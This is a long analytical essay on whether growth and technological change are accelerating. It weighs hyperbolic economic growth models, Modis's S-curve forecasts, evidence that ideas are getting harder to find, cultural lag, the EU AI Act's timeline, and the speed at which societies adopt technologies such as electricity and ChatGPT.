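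The growth rate fell because people had fewer children. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites. Like the economist Oded Galor, he attributes this decline mainly to technology. As production came to need more educated workers, parents had fewer children and spent more on each, so in rich countries higher output, which had once increased the population, began to lead to smaller families.

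World output stopped accelerating soon afterwards. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years and the second about 600. The shortest took 15 years and ended in 1975, and the next took 20 years.

The loop does not fully explain growth in this period. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet output per person grew by a fairly steady 1.7 percent a year. If the number of people determines the supply of ideas, growth per person should have slowed too. A rising share of the population going into research may have made up for slower population growth, but that share cannot rise for ever.

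### How much of the ancient record is guesswork

Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, accepts that growth sped up around the industrial revolution but doubts that it had been speeding up for thousands of years before that. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He thinks a single jump in the growth rate in the centuries around 1800 fits the evidence at least as well and would give no reason to expect another.

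The usual population estimates are about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, growth accelerated, with population doubling about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,140 years in the second. But if there were 255 million people in the year 1, 50 percent more than the usual estimate, the doubling times become 1,670 and 2,040 years, which means growth slowed. That is well within the error range Roodman uses for that date, which is 75 percent either way. The evidence for acceleration between the invention of farming and 1500 therefore depends on a population estimate for the year 1 that is too uncertain to support it.

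Roodman tested whether errors in the old figures mattered. He raised all of them in line with their uncertainty, then lowered all of them, and the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. This test is weaker than it appears, because shifting all the old figures in the same direction largely preserves the shape of the curve, and Garfinkel worries about errors that differ from one date to the next. The many published population histories don't provide independent checks either, since, as Roodman himself says, their authors copied and adjusted one another's numbers. The problem is worse for output, because Roodman assumed that everyone lived on $400 a year in 10,000 BCE and filled most of the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose along with population.

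In the comments under Garfinkel's post, Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to use, but thought dropping them removes only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. Growth continued to accelerate after 1500, when the records are better. A few separate exponentials fit that period badly and need more adjustable numbers than a single curve with random shocks. He added that people take the idea of a few sudden revolutions seriously mainly because of historical folklore, which is no more reliable than the numbers Garfinkel rejects.

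Christiano is right that growth after 1500 did not rise in one clean step, but a transition lasting two or three centuries would also show continuous acceleration while it was under way. Distinguishing such a transition from a much older trend would require good figures from before 1500, which are missing. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which argues for the accelerating picture, calls the fit to past data reasonable but ambiguous. That seems fair for the last five centuries but too favorable for the ten thousand years before them.

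### Whether AI could restore the link

Garfinkel's criticism weakens the historical evidence for the loop, but it does not rule out the loop operating in future. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that world output has accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years, yet output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the past 150. He thinks the fall in fertility reconciles these facts. Labour, capital and technology all grew together, and growth accelerated, as long as higher output led to a larger population. Once higher output stopped increasing the population, labour dropped out of the loop.

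AI systems that could do human work would let labour grow with output again, because an economy could use its output to build more of them. They would also remove a biological limit. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that if output depends on the number of people, doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in how many children people have. Software can be copied in minutes, although adding the chips and electricity to run it takes longer. Davidson asks whether growth could exceed 30 percent a year before 2100. At 30 percent, world output would double every 2.6 years.

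If machines could do all the work, doubling the number of machines would double output without more people. An economy that reinvested a constant share of its output in machines would then grow at a constant percentage rate, even if technology did not improve. A new idea that made every machine more productive would permanently raise that rate. In today's economy, the same idea would raise output once, and growth would then return to its old rate, because higher output does not increase the number of workers. With machine workers, a steady flow of ideas would keep raising the growth rate.

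In an earlier post, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson accepts that new ideas may become harder to find. If each discovery takes more effort than the last, a society needs an exponentially growing number of researchers just to keep growth steady. That would explain why the growth rate has not risen since about 1880. But if higher output also produces more researchers, their number can grow faster than exponentially and more than offset the rising difficulty.

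A version of Roodman's model with separate inputs for technology, capital, population and education shows how much harder research could get before growth stopped tending to explode or collapse. From US data for 1930 to 2015, he estimates that each time technology doubles, a given research budget adds only about an eighth as much to it as before. In his model, the tendency to explode or collapse lasts until that fraction falls to 1/512. The margin is this wide only if every input, including the workforce, responds to output, so it would apply to an economy of AI workers but not to the present one.

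Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They thought growth could plausibly become about ten times faster than today's if AI could broadly replace human labour. They also examined nine counter-arguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. They judged most of these unlikely to decide the question alone, but thought high confidence in explosive growth was not yet justified.

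Bottlenecks can slow the loop, because it needs AI to replace nearly all human work, not just most of it. Suppose AI takes over 90 percent of the work of producing everything, while the other 10 percent takes people as long as it does now. Even if everyone moves into the remaining jobs, output can rise at most tenfold, however good the AI becomes. Growth then slows until someone automates the rest.

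A tenfold rise would still be enormous, but it would count as explosive only if it came quickly. Over twenty years it would mean growth of 12 percent a year, and over eight years 33 percent, which is above Davidson's threshold. Partial automation could therefore cause a few years of explosive growth without restoring the loop, but only if firms adopted it within a decade and governments let them.

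## The argument that progress slows down

People expect a slowdown for two separate reasons. Modis argues that growth under competition eventually reaches a limit, so every exponential is the early part of an S-curve. A group of economists finds that each further percentage point of growth takes more research than the last, but makes no claim about a limit.

### Exponentials as the early part of S-curves

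In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), Modis claims that every exponential in a real growth process belongs to some S-curve. His longer statement of the case, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), starts from the logistic equation, which biologists apply to rabbits in a fenced field. Its solution is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the formula is almost the same as M·e^(α(t − t₀)), a plain exponential. When the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, that exponential stands higher by p/(1 − p), which is 15 percent when p is 13 percent and 100 percent at the midpoint.

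Modis thinks nobody could confuse an exponential curve with an S-curve once they are 15 percent apart, at which point the ceiling is only about seven times the current level. He adds that a process cannot seriously affect society until it reaches about 10 percent of its ceiling. He concludes that by the time an exponential trend looks alarming, it can grow by only about another factor of ten. In his examples of American oil production, transistor counts and world population, he places the start of serious effects at between 7 and 13 percent of the ceiling.

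Those percentages depend on knowing the ceiling, and for transistors Modis simply required his curve to level off by the late 2020s. In using the 10 percent rule, he also assumes what he needs to show. If computing could still improve a trillionfold, it would already have transformed offices and factories while still at a tiny fraction of its ceiling.

The method has had successes. Modis fitted an S-curve to AIDS deaths in the United States up to 1988, when some forecasters feared AIDS threatened human survival. He projected that AIDS deaths would level off at 2.3 percent of all deaths, and the figures up to 1998 stayed close to his curve.

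### Why an early fit cannot find the ceiling

Three readings at equal intervals determine a logistic curve exactly. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the reciprocals of the readings, then

1/M = (z₁z₃ − z₂²) / (z₁ + z₃ − 2z₂)

In exponential growth, z₁z₃ equals z₂², so the numerator is zero and the ceiling is infinite. Early in an S-curve, z₁z₃ and z₂² are nearly equal, and a small error in one reading can change them by more than the difference between them.

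Suppose the true ceiling is 1,000. An observer takes three readings, spaced by the time the quantity takes to double when it is small. The first two are exact and the third is wrong by 1 percent.

| Level at the third reading | Ceiling if that reading is 1% too low | Ceiling if it is 1% too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% of the ceiling | 490 | none |
| 13% | 766 | 1,443 |
| 50% | 927 | 1,088 |
| 80% | 954 | 1,055 |

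At 4 percent of the ceiling, the readings are 9.9, 19.6 and 38.5. Raising the last one to 38.8 makes the growth look slightly faster than exponential, so no finite ceiling fits. At the midpoint, the same error changes the estimated ceiling by less than 10 percent. More readings reduce the problem, but real measurements are usually off by more than 1 percent, and real growth rarely follows a perfect logistic.

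Modis and a colleague calculated that a ceiling estimated from the beginning of an S-curve can be off by up to 75 percent either way. His two fits to world population suggest that the error can be even larger. The curve he fitted to the years 1900 to 2009 implies a ceiling of no more than about 15 billion people, while the one he fitted to the years 0 to 2000 levels off at 1.75 trillion around the year 2700. Reducing the second figure by 75 percent still leaves more than 400 billion.

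He suggests that both curves could be right, because a large S-curve can consist of many small ones. If so, a population that stops growing in this century may have reached its limit or may only be pausing, and the fit can't show which.

### How his forecasts turned out

Modis wrote in *The end of the internet rush* (2005) that the boom years were over. At the time, 68 percent of Americans were online. By 2012 he was writing that the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72 percent. The World Bank series *Internet users for the United States*, available on the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data service, FRED, gives 75 percent for both 2007 and 2015. It then jumps to 86 percent in 2016 and reaches 93 percent in 2022 and 95 percent in 2024.

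A rise of eleven points in one year would mean about 35 million new users, so a change in how surveyors counted them may explain part of the jump. Either way, 72 percent was not the ceiling. Modis did say that a new phase of growth could follow a lull of about ten years, and the American figures happen to look like that. But the higher the next phase can go, the less it means to call 72 percent a ceiling. He also forecast that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would reach 33 percent within ten years, whereas about two-thirds of all people were online by 2022.

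His other predicted ceilings have held up no better. He expected transistor counts to rise at most eightfold from their 2012 level. His newest example, an Intel processor, had about 3 billion transistors, which puts the limit near 25 billion. Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell processor has 208 billion, although it is a graphics processor and spreads them over two pieces of silicon. He also placed the midpoint of the rise in American economic output around 2013, after which yearly gains should have shrunk. Output rose more in the next ten years than in the ten before, partly because the earlier decade included the financial crisis.

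Modis's broadest forecast is about the pace of change itself. He collects lists of historical turning points and defines the importance of each as the amount of change multiplied by the time until the next one. He treats the main turning points as equally important, so a shorter gap means a larger change. Extending an exponential curve put the next turning points in 2009, 2015 and 2018, while his S-curve put them in 2033 and 2078. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, written about twenty years after the original, he observed that none of the exponential curve's turning points had appeared.

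In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a turning point comparable to the Internet. It came ten years before the date projected from his S-curve and fourteen years after the one projected from the exponential curve. He refitted the S-curve to 14 turning points since the domestication of fire and now expects the next one around 2050 to 2052.

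Both fits put the fastest change at about the time the data end. The 2012 chapter's curve peaks in the mid-1990s, at the Internet, the last event on its list. The 2025 curve peaks at milestone 13.75 of 14. Early fits to Sandberg and colleagues' simulated epidemic also wrongly put the peak near the end of the data, so the milestone data provide little evidence that the pace of change has peaked.

### Kurzweil's reply

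In a comment published with *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil replied that he had made "the exact same point about S-curves" in his own book. He also rejected most of the examples, arguing that the number of people doing anything must eventually stop growing and that the number of transistors on a chip measures only one technology. He said his own measure, calculations per second per dollar, had shown no slowdown.

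Kurzweil puts the final physical limit on computing trillions of times above the level at the time, so he and Modis disagree mainly about when growth will level off. If computing power doubled every year, it would reach Modis's limit, a tenfold increase, in a little over three years. A trillionfold increase, the scale of Kurzweil's limit, would take about forty.

Modis's better objection to the chain of technologies is that a rapid S-curve is usually followed by a lull of similar length before the next one starts, so growth comes in steps. Italian railways spread in three waves, and chemists discovered the stable elements in four phases. Kurzweil replies that successive technologies have already produced smooth exponentials in computing, and his record of 49 machines supports this. But the railways did not grow this smoothly, so the same can't be assumed of every industry.

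He also points out that better hardware is only part of progress in computing. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. This is one example from one field, but it shows how computers could become more capable even if chips stopped improving.

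### An S-curve model of AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied the idea of successive S-curves to AI. They fitted the sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research since the 1950s, to a yearly count of notable AI systems up to 2023. The curves' midpoints fall in 1957, 1993 and 2024. On this model, AI development was fastest around 2024, and the current wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers make a fundamental theoretical breakthrough. A separate count of AI papers gave almost the same dates.

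The three-wave model fits the count much better than an exponential does. It scores 168.6 against the exponential's 443.7 on a standard measure that penalises extra adjustable numbers, where lower is better. But a formula that researchers use for financial bubbles, in which growth speeds up towards a critical date, scores almost the same in that comparison, at 168.9. The data therefore cannot show whether the current wave is about to peak or growth is about to run away.

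Jin and colleagues' estimate of the ceiling also depends on how they fit nearly the same data. They fitted one curve to the total number of systems and separate curves to systems from universities, from companies and from collaborations between the two. The three separate curves add up to 768 systems in 2023, almost the same as the 771 on the curve for the total. But together they level off at about 1,255 systems, while the curve for the total levels off at about 1,743, almost 40 percent higher.

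The model implies about 91 new notable systems in 2026, compared with 96 at the peak. That difference is too small to notice, so this year's count can hardly test the model. The evidence so far on what the systems can do points against a slowdown, since Nguyen and Fithian still described the growth of METR's time horizons as exponential in 2026. The number of new systems can level off while each one improves on the last by more than before, for example because companies put their money into fewer and larger models.

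### The rising cost of ideas

The economists' argument needs no ceiling. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If an industry improves by 2 percent a year with 1,000 researchers, and later needs 2,000 to improve at the same rate, its research productivity has halved. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers needed therefore doubled about every ten years.

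Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in many other areas. For crops, they compared growth in yields with the amount of research on them, and for medicine, they looked at new drugs and the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease. Across the whole American economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an early draft, research effort must therefore double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

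That is an increase of about 5.5 percent a year, or roughly 200-fold in a century. At that rate, if 1 percent of a country's workers do research and its workforce stays the same size, every worker would be a researcher after 86 years. Other countries can supply more researchers for a time, as China has, and machines might do some of the work. Without such additions, growth has to slow eventually.

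How much progress would slow depends on why research productivity falls. Suppose new ideas raise output per person by 2 percent a year today and the number of researchers stays fixed from now on. If productivity halves every 13 years regardless of what researchers discover, growth drops to 1 percent after 13 years and half a percent after 26, and output per person never rises more than about 46 percent above today's level. If productivity falls because researchers find the easy ideas first, it falls more slowly as they make fewer discoveries. Output per person then doubles in a century and keeps growing, compared with a sevenfold increase under steady 2 percent growth. The second explanation seems more plausible, because a field does not get harder when nobody works on it.

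A common explanation for why new ideas take more research effort is that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reviews this explanation and two others, which are that narrow specialisms make it harder to combine ideas and that research has moved to larger, slower and more cautious teams. The review also reports disagreement over whether research productivity is declining. Some critics think ideas are getting easier to find, and others think the measurement is flawed. The review identifies at least five measures of research productivity, which do not rise and fall together.

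One weakness of the measure is that much research aims at improvements that barely show up in economic growth. A team that makes a car safer or a drug easier to tolerate adds to the number of researchers but may add little to measured output. Narrower studies avoid some of this by counting research on a single product, but they can miss the progress made when researchers abandon an old product for a better one. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy compares the results with evidence from other papers and also finds that improvements take more and more research, with some exceptions.

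### From costlier ideas to slower progress

Ideas for improving chips got harder to find for decades, but chip density kept doubling about every two years because companies added researchers as fast as research productivity fell. Bloom and colleagues attribute exponential growth to this rise in effort. Their result is compatible with Kurzweil's trend and with his explanation of it, since he also counts growing investment among the causes. It conflicts with the idea that the trend can continue without growing investment.

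The decline is also measured in percentage growth per researcher. Twenty doublings over forty years multiply the number of transistors on a chip by about a million. If research effort rose 18-fold, each researcher in the later period was adding more than 50,000 times as many transistors per chip as one in the 1970s. Research became far more productive when measured by transistors added. Percentages are the right measure for deciding whether an exponential can continue, but "ideas are getting harder to find" does not mean that each researcher contributes less in every sense.

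Across the whole economy, rising research effort has not fully made up for falling research productivity. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, the economist Robert Gordon calculates that American output per hour grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6 percent a year from 1970 to 2014. He argues that electricity, the car, running water and modern medicine changed daily life in ways that can happen only once. For example, once a house has indoor plumbing, later inventions can't save its occupants the time they used to spend carrying water.

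At Gordon's average rates, the absolute amount added to output per hour each year also fell after 1970 and did not return to its 1970 level until about 2004. His historical figures are strong evidence that growth in a leading economy can slow while computers improve exponentially, but weaker evidence about the future, because nobody in 1870 could have listed the inventions that would raise growth after 1920. Some economists also think official statistics miss much of the value of free digital services, although these services would have to be worth a great deal to close a growth gap of more than a percentage point a year.

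### Counting inventions and breakthroughs

In 2005, the physicist Jonathan Huebner concluded that innovation per person had peaked in 1873, and he expected it to fall to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024. He took more than 7,000 events from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population.

Critics objected that Huebner's results depended on one book's choice of events. Dividing by population makes this problem worse. The number of people more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so the book would have needed more than four times as many entries per year just to show a constant rate. Editors with limited space are unlikely to allow that. Huebner's second measure, American patents per resident, peaked around 1915 and then fell, but it has since risen above that peak. Patent counts depend on the law as well as on inventiveness, so neither the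 fall nor the recovery is strong evidence of a change in inventiveness. Even if Huebner was right about innovation per person, the total number of innovations could still have risen.

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that scientific papers and patents had become less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. They measured disruption with an index that runs from −1 to 1, based on the idea that a disruptive discovery makes people stop citing what came before it. A work's score rises when a later paper cites it but none of its references, and falls when a later paper cites both. Papers that cite only the references pull the score towards zero.

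Other researchers had seen the pattern earlier. A 2017 study of 2.9 million American patents, included in the literature inventory *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), found that the average patent was less disruptive than those of the late 1970s and early 1980s.

The later dispute concerns missing data. If a database has no references for a paper, it cannot show that later papers cite those references too, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. References are missing more often for old papers than for new ones. Suppose the true average score is always 0.05, but references are missing for 20 percent of old papers and 2 percent of recent ones. The measured average then falls from 0.24 to 0.07, a drop of about 70 percent without any change in science.

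*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the finding against this objection and cites several other studies that report a decline. One covers 2,500 highly cited papers from 1931 to 1987 and finds a decline even after allowing for differences between fields, journals and authors. Another covers 20 million papers and 4 million patents and finds that the decline got steeper after 2000. The studies draw on several databases, so a fault in one database cannot explain all the results. However, old papers can lack references in every database, so the agreement would be more convincing if someone had checked the records by hand.

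Even a real decline would not show that science is running out of discoveries. The study of 20 million papers links part of the decline to remote collaboration, because remote teams do less early conceptual work. The same people produce less disruptive work when they collaborate remotely, so universities and companies could reverse some of the decline by organising research differently. Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents each year stayed roughly constant while the total grew enormously. Each breakthrough now takes more effort, but by this measure breakthroughs arrive about as often as before.

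## Whether society falls behind technology or sets its pace

Most inventions have little effect until people use them, and using them well can mean changing habits, firms and laws. Writers on the subject mostly agree that these change slowly. Some conclude that society falls behind technology, while others conclude that society sets the pace, because technology's effects depend on these changes.

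Whether society falls behind technology or sets its pace depends largely on whether the technology can take effect before people adjust to it. A new machine can injure a worker on the day a factory installs it, but it may not raise output until managers rearrange the building.

### Half a century of industrial accidents

William Ogburn set out his theory of cultural lag in 1922. He distinguished material culture, such as houses and machines, from adaptive culture, meaning the customs, beliefs and laws people use to cope with material conditions. In his theory, material conditions change first and adaptive culture follows after a delay, during which the old rules fit the new conditions badly. He did not think material change always comes first. According to the encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag*, he later cited early Buddhist India as a place where religion drove change in other areas of culture.

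Ogburn's main test was compensation for injured workers in the United States. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue and show that the employer had been negligent. He thought this suited an age of simple tools and few accidents. Railways and powered machinery made accidents common, yet no state had a compensation law in force before 1910.

Ogburn dated the end of the lag to around 1915, by which time most industrial states had compensation laws. He had no early accident records to date its start, so he applied the 1913 death rate, about one in a thousand a year, to the 3.5 million men who worked in industry in 1870. That gave 3,500 deaths in 1870, and he judged that the country had needed compensation laws since some time between 1850 and 1870. The lag was therefore about half a century. At the same death rate, 300,000 men would have died in industrial accidents between 1870 and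 1910.

The end date is well established, but the start date is Ogburn's opinion about when the law should have changed. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of cultural lag, reports that critics attacked the idea as subjective and that it appealed to social scientists who wanted to look impartial while taking sides. Another of Ogburn's examples fits that description. He described American workers' organising by trade rather than by industry as a lag, but only someone who wants stronger unions would see it that way.

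Another country's law is a better starting point. Germany passed its accident insurance law in 1884, so the United States was about 30 years behind another industrial country.

Ogburn's own evidence also shows that the law could change quickly. An English court in 1837 and an American court in 1841 freed employers from liability for accidents caused by a fellow worker. The United States had fewer than 3,000 miles of railway in 1840, so judges adapted to the new industry almost at once, in the employers' favour. Courts later struck down early compensation laws in Maryland, Montana and New York. Once states began to pass compensation laws that survived, 42 of the 48 states had one within about ten years. Much of the delay came from people who had power over the law and little reason to change it.

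### Old emotions and new machines

The writer Alvin Toffler applied the idea of a lag to individuals. In *Future Shock* (1970) he argued that too much change in too short a time leaves people disoriented and even ill. He divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes and wrote that people had spent some 650 of them in caves, while nearly all the goods people used daily in 1970 dated from the 800th. This comparison has the same weakness as Kurzweil's milestone chart, because the things people use at any date will mostly be recent.

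Toffler based his claim about illness on the work of the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe. They gave points to events in a person's life and found that people with high totals fell ill more often. The death of a spouse and divorce score highest on their list. Their research links illness to upheaval in private life, which people also suffered when technology hardly changed.

In 2009 the biologist E. O. Wilson said in a debate at Harvard that humanity has "Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology". Ogburn had examined an older version of this remark, that modern people are cave dwellers living in a city. He accepted that inherited human nature had hardly changed in thousands of years, but he did not think this proved that people are badly suited to modern life. Nobody had shown that cave dwellers were perfectly suited to their own way of life, and people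 can also change their culture to suit their nature. Office workers, for example, exercise to make up for sitting at a desk. An old instinct may or may not cause trouble in a new setting, so each case needs to be checked.

"Medieval institutions" is the least accurate part of Wilson's remark. Parliaments and universities date from the Middle Ages, but social insurance and votes for women came much later, and most of the agencies that regulate technology are less than 150 years old.

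### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant and other legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the gap between new technology and the law that governs it. David Collingridge had already explained this gap as a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments could easily steer it, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and firms depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Some of the delay in lawmaking is therefore the time it takes to find out what the law should cover.

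Laws can also become outdated without being changed. In 1986 the US Congress gave emails weaker protection once a provider had stored them for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive then, and few people kept old messages on a provider's computer. By 2010 people had started keeping their old emails, and a federal appeals court ruled that the police needed a warrant to get emails from a provider.

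The European Union's AI Act allows a more exact measurement because every step has a date. Its most demanding requirements apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models begin |
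| August 2026 | Original start of most high-risk duties |
| December 2027 | New start of most high-risk duties |
| August 2028 | New start for AI in products such as machinery, originally August 2027 |

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the new dates come from an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026. Most high-risk duties will now begin six years and seven months after the Commission proposed them, and five years after ChatGPT's release.

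Making the law took only half of that time, three years and three months from proposal to entry into force. The remaining three years and four months are for preparation, partly because the bodies that write the technical standards fell behind. The Commission proposed the Act 19 months before ChatGPT was released, so it was not reacting late. Its proposal set rules for particular uses of AI, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

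The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it took effect eight months later, six days before the duties were due to start. The same amendment bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. European legislators can evidently act within a year when they face a deadline and broadly agree, so their laws do not always take six years and seven months.

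### Electric motors in old factories

Ogburn described machines that did harm while the law stayed the same. The economist Paul David (1990) studied the history of electricity, a technology that had little effect for decades, to explain why computers had barely affected productivity statistics. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* calls this puzzle the Solow paradox, after the economist Robert Solow.

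In 1899, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly another twenty years to reach half. According to Devine (1983), motors supplied about 78 percent of the power for factory machinery by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

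Much of the delay came from the design of factory buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Machines had to stand close to the shafts, and a breakdown could stop them all. Many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved some fuel. They gained far more once every machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But an owner with a sound building and a working steam engine had little reason to scrap them, so many of these gains came only with new factories.

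Firms avoid some of this cost with AI, since a company can start using a chatbot in an afternoon without scrapping anything. The other cause of delay still applies, because managers have to work out which jobs to reorganise and how.

### How long technologies take to reach a country

Electrification could be an unusually slow case. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The lags varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years around an average of 47 in an earlier version of the paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2008). They also found that lags had been shortening throughout the previous two centuries, so the digital revolution did not start the trend.

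In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended the work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and solar power, and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spinning machinery | 1779 | 117 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
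| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Across all 31 technologies, the adoption lag shrinks by 1.1 percent for each year later a technology was invented, so it halves about every 62 years. By these figures, societies have become exponentially faster at taking up new technology, but their speed doubles much more slowly than that of computing.

Some of this improvement is an artifact of the data. The records for 4G end in 2023, so its measured lag cannot exceed 14 years, whereas spinning machinery has had more than two centuries to reach the last countries. The slowest adopters of recent technologies are not in the data yet. The figures for mobile networks also count people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

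The lag also depends on the date chosen for the invention. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973 and get a lag of 37 years, but electric cars were on the roads in the 1890s. Similarly, AI took more than sixty years to reach the general public if the count starts with the first neural networks that could learn, which researchers built in the 1950s, but almost no time if it starts with ChatGPT.

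A technology can also arrive everywhere without people using it much. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that over two centuries the adoption lags of rich and poor countries had converged, while the extent of use had diverged. According to Fink and colleagues, developing economies use a technology about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones.

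### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from invention to effect into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. People then learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later that year, they argue that each stage has its own speed limit and that many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so a better model cannot remove them, even if it designed itself.

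"AI as Normal Technology" does not call AI trivial; it compares it to electricity. Nor does it predict that AI's abilities will stop improving. It argues that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities advance quickly, so people should judge the theory by evidence about adoption, not by whether a new model is disappointing or impressive.

Air traffic control has been cited as an example of a slow institution because it still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Prospect adds the example of radiology, where adoption was not slow. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said about a decade ago that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic has since embraced the technology and now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet it employs 55 percent more radiologists. Hinton was wrong about how AI would affect the demand for radiologists,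 probably because reading scans is only part of their job.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but they take much longer to make it part of their work. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day. But Narayanan and Kapoor also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. This weakens their example, because the obstacle was largely that users had to choose the model from a menu, which OpenAI could fix with a product update.

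The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* accuses the essay of choosing its comparisons to make adoption look slow. A much-quoted survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but the essay stresses that they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The critique also argues that a transformation can be slow and still be unlike any earlier one. That is a fair objection to the word "normal", but it doesn't challenge the claim about speed.

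### Users, firms and profits

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues the opposite, that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Its best-known evidence is that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such charts compare a free, useful website with social networks, which are of little use until one's friends join, and with Netflix, which charged a subscription. They add that a two-month count includes people who were only curious, and that nobody could reorganise their work in that time. They also thought growth had slowed sharply after the first rush, since ChatGPT took a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million.

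Later figures count against that last point, because ChatGPT's growth has lasted too long to be a burst of curiosity. It had 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, about one in seven people worldwide. The number doubled roughly every nine and a half months for almost three years.

Firms have moved more slowly. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, and the share that did rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. The Bureau then asked a broader question, about use in any business function, and got 18 percent. That jump came mostly from the new wording, so the two series are not directly comparable. The share on the broader question reached 22 percent by July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026).

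*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyses answers from November 2025 to January 2026 in more detail. The 18 percent of firms that used AI employed 32 percent of workers, because large firms use it more. Among adopters, 57 percent used AI in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Employees in 23 percent of firms used AI for their own tasks, including in some firms that had not adopted it. Firms expected the adoption rate to reach 22 percent within six months, and it did, about on time. They appear to know their own plans well, which makes their expectations more useful than most forecasts about AI.

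If adoption follows an S-curve that levels off at 100 percent, the rise from 18 to 22 percent in eight months implies that half of firms will use AI by late 2029. Rounding alone in the two survey figures could put that date anywhere from early 2029 to early 2031, and nobody knows the share at which adoption will actually level off. Even early 2031 is only a little over eight years after ChatGPT's release, whereas electric motors took about 35 years after their first use in a factory to supply half of factory power.

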